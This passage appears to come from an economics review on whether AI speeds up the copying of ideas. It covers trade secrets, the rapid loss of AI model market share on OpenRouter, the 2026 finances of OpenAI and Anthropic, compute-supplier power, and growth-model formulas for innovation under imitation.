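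Medicines show why this assumption matters. Drug companies depend heavily on patents because makers of generic drugs do not have to repeat the original clinical trials. By contrast, a company that copies a rival's aircraft still has to test and certify its own version.

### Can AI uncover what firms know?

Patents are public, so a competitor could use AI to read every one in a field and search for variants that do the same job without infringing. The inventor could use the same AI to find and patent those variants first, so it is unclear which of them would gain.

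Inventions made by AI may not qualify for a patent. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* notes that decisions by the US Patent Office limit protection for AI-generated inventions, which makes secrecy more attractive. Trade secrets are already worth more to American businesses than patents, at about $5 trillion, according to *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*.

AI probably threatens trade secrets more than patents. US law lets anyone discover a trade secret independently or by taking apart a product they have bought, and it does not protect information that others can readily work out in these ways. If a rival's AI could deduce a manufacturing process from the finished product in an afternoon, the inventor might lose both the secret and the right to sue.

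Chatterji and colleagues ask how long AI would need to uncover a competitor's most valuable secrets. That length of time is the lead in the table above, and it also matters for outsourcing. A carmaker that makes its own batteries to keep the chemistry secret might as well buy them from the cheapest supplier if every supplier's AI could work out the chemistry anyway.

Firms may also reveal their ideas by using AI. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that an inventor has to describe an idea to find a buyer, which makes the idea easier to copy. *Black Box Absorption* (2025) extends this problem to AI models, which could absorb ideas that users type into them. A firm can reduce the risk by running a model on its own computers.

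AI can also help firms hold on to what their employees know. IPWatchdog's *AI is Raising the Stakes on Intellectual Capital and IP Rights* (2026) argues that a bank, for example, can now turn a senior loan officer's instinct for who will repay into software and protect it as a trade secret. But the software is much easier to steal than the officer's instinct.

None of these works measures how much AI shortens the time it takes to copy an idea. The premise that AI speeds up copying is plausible for software and for processes that leave traces in a product, but much weaker for knowledge that stays inside a factory or a private dataset.

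### Copying was already slowing down

Copying seems to have slowed in the United States before AI agents arrived, and growth did not benefit. Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, modelled industries in which a leading firm competes with a laggard that can learn from it. Of the several possible causes they compared, slower learning from the leaders best explained rising market concentration and falling business dynamism.

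Slower copying makes each idea more profitable, but it also weakens competition. A leader without a close rival loses little by not innovating, and a firm that is far behind may stop trying to catch up. Akcigit and Ates's evidence is indirect, because they inferred the speed of learning from its effects. But it fits research cited by the Economic Innovation Group showing that the most productive firms have been pulling away from the rest.

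Somewhat faster copying could raise growth, because laggards would become more productive as soon as they adopted better methods and leaders would have to innovate to stay ahead. Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2005 that British firms innovated most when competition was moderate. But AI could shorten innovators' leads so much that few projects would be profitable.

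Studies of earlier AI do not show that it generally helped lagging firms. Tania Babina and colleagues reported in 2024 that US firms that hired more AI specialists in the 2010s grew faster, mainly through new products. Most of that growth was at firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

Shi, Srinivasan and Zakerinia (2024) also found, in *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms*, that a small group of firms made most AI innovations outside the IT industry. However, these firms had relatively low market shares before they began innovating in AI, so AI may have helped some challengers. Investors valued AI patents 6 percent more than comparable patents, presumably because they expected the owners to keep some of the profit. Both studies mostly cover a time when firms needed specialists to build AI. Now that a laggard can rent the same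 model as the leader, the results could differ.

### Profit moves to what stays scarce

Some firms that can copy an idea lack the means to use it. The management scholar David Teece argued in 1986 that the profit from an easily copied invention often goes to whoever owns the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as factories and distribution. With AI, these could also include compute, private data, loyal customers and regulatory approval.

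Suppose AI finds 1,000 equally good products at a cost of $100,000 each. Each product would earn $2 million a year, but there are only enough factories to make 100 of them. Since 900 inventors will end up without a factory, all of the inventors undercut each other until an idea sells for little more than it cost to find, and the factory owners keep almost all of the profit.

Chatterji and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which there are so many ideas that most go unused because other inputs are scarce. Imitators would then be less of a threat, because a firm with a spare factory could choose an unused idea instead of competing over someone else's.

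Research continues in such an economy if the owners of scarce assets pay for it. A factory owner gains from a better product even if the design is easy to copy, as long as rivals lack the capacity to make it. This would favour established firms, whereas in Howitt and Aghion's model outsiders have the most reason to innovate. High profits would encourage others to build factories, so this protection would last only as long as construction takes. A licence or a unique set of data could protect a firm for much longer.

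### AI companies as a test case

AI companies already lose their leads quickly. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed 358 versions of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

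These versions lost revenue to better products rather than to copies, so the study measures the chance of being replaced, not the speed of imitation. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily. Even so, leading versions took between nine weeks (in programming) and seven months (in role-play) to lose half their share, and in translation their share did not decline.

Companies have kept investing anyway, partly because the market has grown quickly. Total revenue on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so a version still on sale after a year earned about as much as it had at the start. If the market had grown only as fast as the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, that version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

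The know-how behind a model also keeps its value longer than the model does. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 39 to 50 percent a year, much more slowly than a single version loses its market. The slower decline matters because few versions could repay their cost alone. To repay a cost of $500 million at a 60 percent profit margin, a version would need to reach an annual sales rate of roughly $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion within a month of launch.

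Zhang and colleagues also conclude that AI companies invest too little in better models, because the business that a better model takes from rivals is worth only about three quarters of the benefit to customers that its developer cannot charge for. This result depends on a simplified model of demand and assumes that rivals do not change their strategies.

The companies grew fast in 2026 but made little profit. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That was about 50 percent more than in the second quarter, but its operating loss still grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in.

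Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. Its filing for a stock-market listing shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The loss included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, less than 4 percent of sales.

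Much of Anthropic's spending went to the owners of compute. Computing and infrastructure made up more than half of its $34.5 billion in expenses over the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts, according to Anthropic's filing. This fits the idea that profit goes to the owners of whatever is scarce, although these payments also cover the cost of chips and electricity.

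Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, half of it by the end of 2030, to secure cheaper compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company cannot cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts listed in its original filing. If rivals overtook its models, Anthropic would lose customers but still owe most of this money.

These losses show that investors who expect a very large market will finance research even if it gives a company only a short lead over its competitors. They do not prove that research on AI is unprofitable, because the accounts combine the cost of serving today's customers with the cost of developing future models, and a fast-growing company can lose money for years before its research pays off.

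### When the supplier of AI takes the profit

Most firms will rent AI rather than build it. Chatterji and colleagues warn that if a few companies control transformative AI, they can raise costs and reduce margins for the firms that rent it. Buyers may also reduce those firms' margins, because an AI agent shopping for a consumer can keep looking for a better price long after a person would stop.

An AI supplier can discourage research even if it charges nothing extra while the research is going on. The product in the second row of the table costs $1 million to develop and earns $2 million before imitators arrive. If it runs on one company's AI, that company could raise its price by $1 million after the launch. The developer would keep selling because it has already spent the research money, but it would not recover its costs, so a developer that foresaw the increase would not start the research.

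The supplier may also compete with its customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI and also offers its own application. The company can favour that application by giving rival applications worse service. Its incentive to do this weakens if customers can switch suppliers easily, and software that routes requests between several AI models is making switching easier. The paper's main model has only one supplier, whereas businesses could choose among three large ones in April 2026.

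Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) that control of complementary assets would probably lead to a concentrated AI market. In the OpenRouter data, three developers had about four fifths of the market in spring 2026, which supports their argument. But the price of a given level of quality fell by about 70 percent a year, mainly because new models offered more for the same money. So far, concentration has not given suppliers much lasting power over customers who can switch, though a firm that has built its procedures around one model is in a weaker position.

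An AI supplier's profit can also fall when the firms that rent its AI compete harder on price. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), this competition lowers the firms' prices and raises demand for the AI, but the firms also use less data to adapt it to their products. Competition on quality always raises the supplier's profit, which gives the supplier some reason to leave its customers enough profit to improve their products.

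Another response is for supplier and customer to merge. The data company Databricks, for example, bought the model developer MosaicML in 2023. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds that a merged firm has more reason to adapt the AI to its needs because it no longer pays a licence fee. But if the firm has to use its own model, it cannot switch when a newcomer offers one that is cheaper to adapt.

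### Adding imitation and compute suppliers to a growth model

Several of the growth models described earlier give research a fixed share of output, so research continues however little profit it brings. To include appropriability, a model needs an imitation rate that depends on AI. Howitt and Aghion's formula for the value of an innovation then becomes

value = yearly profit / (interest rate + replacement rate + imitation rate)

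If firms enter research until the value of an innovation equals its cost, then

replacement rate = yearly profit / cost − interest rate − imitation rate

Each replacement is an improvement, so the replacement rate is also the pace of innovation. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) uses a similar entry decision to argue that AI will make innovation more frequent by lowering its cost. A higher imitation rate makes innovation less frequent.

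With the earlier numbers, a cost of $10 million and an average of ten years before imitation give 0.05 innovations a year, or one every 20 years. If the cost falls to $1 million and imitation takes one year, there is almost one innovation a year. If imitation takes one year but the cost falls only to $5.5 million, the result is negative, so nobody does research. Whether the same increase in imitation comes with much faster innovation or none therefore depends on how much AI reduces the cost.

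Growth depends on the size of each innovation as well as the pace of innovation. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, firms choose narrower combinations of ideas, which under some conditions are not the best ones for society.

The model should also include a market for compute in which suppliers can charge more than their costs. Suppose innovation costs $1 million and imitation takes one year. If the supplier takes a quarter of the yearly profit, innovation slows by about half, and if it takes 48 percent, research stops. If imitation took ten years, the supplier could take up to 92 percent before research stopped. Supplier power is therefore much more harmful when imitation is fast. The damage would be smaller if suppliers spent their profit on their own research.

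Imitation could also weaken the feedback loops that lead to explosive growth. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, 1 percent more AI labour eventually improves chips by f/β percent. If it also makes copying easier, so that firms reduce the share of income they spend on chip research by ε percent, the improvement is only (f − ε)/β percent. With f and β both at 0.2, an ε of 0.1 would cut the contribution of chip research from 1 to 0.5. A constant supplier markup would reduce the amount of research without changing the strength of the loop. There are no estimates of ε, but it may be small for chips, because a rival with a perfect copy of the design still needs a factory that can make the chip.
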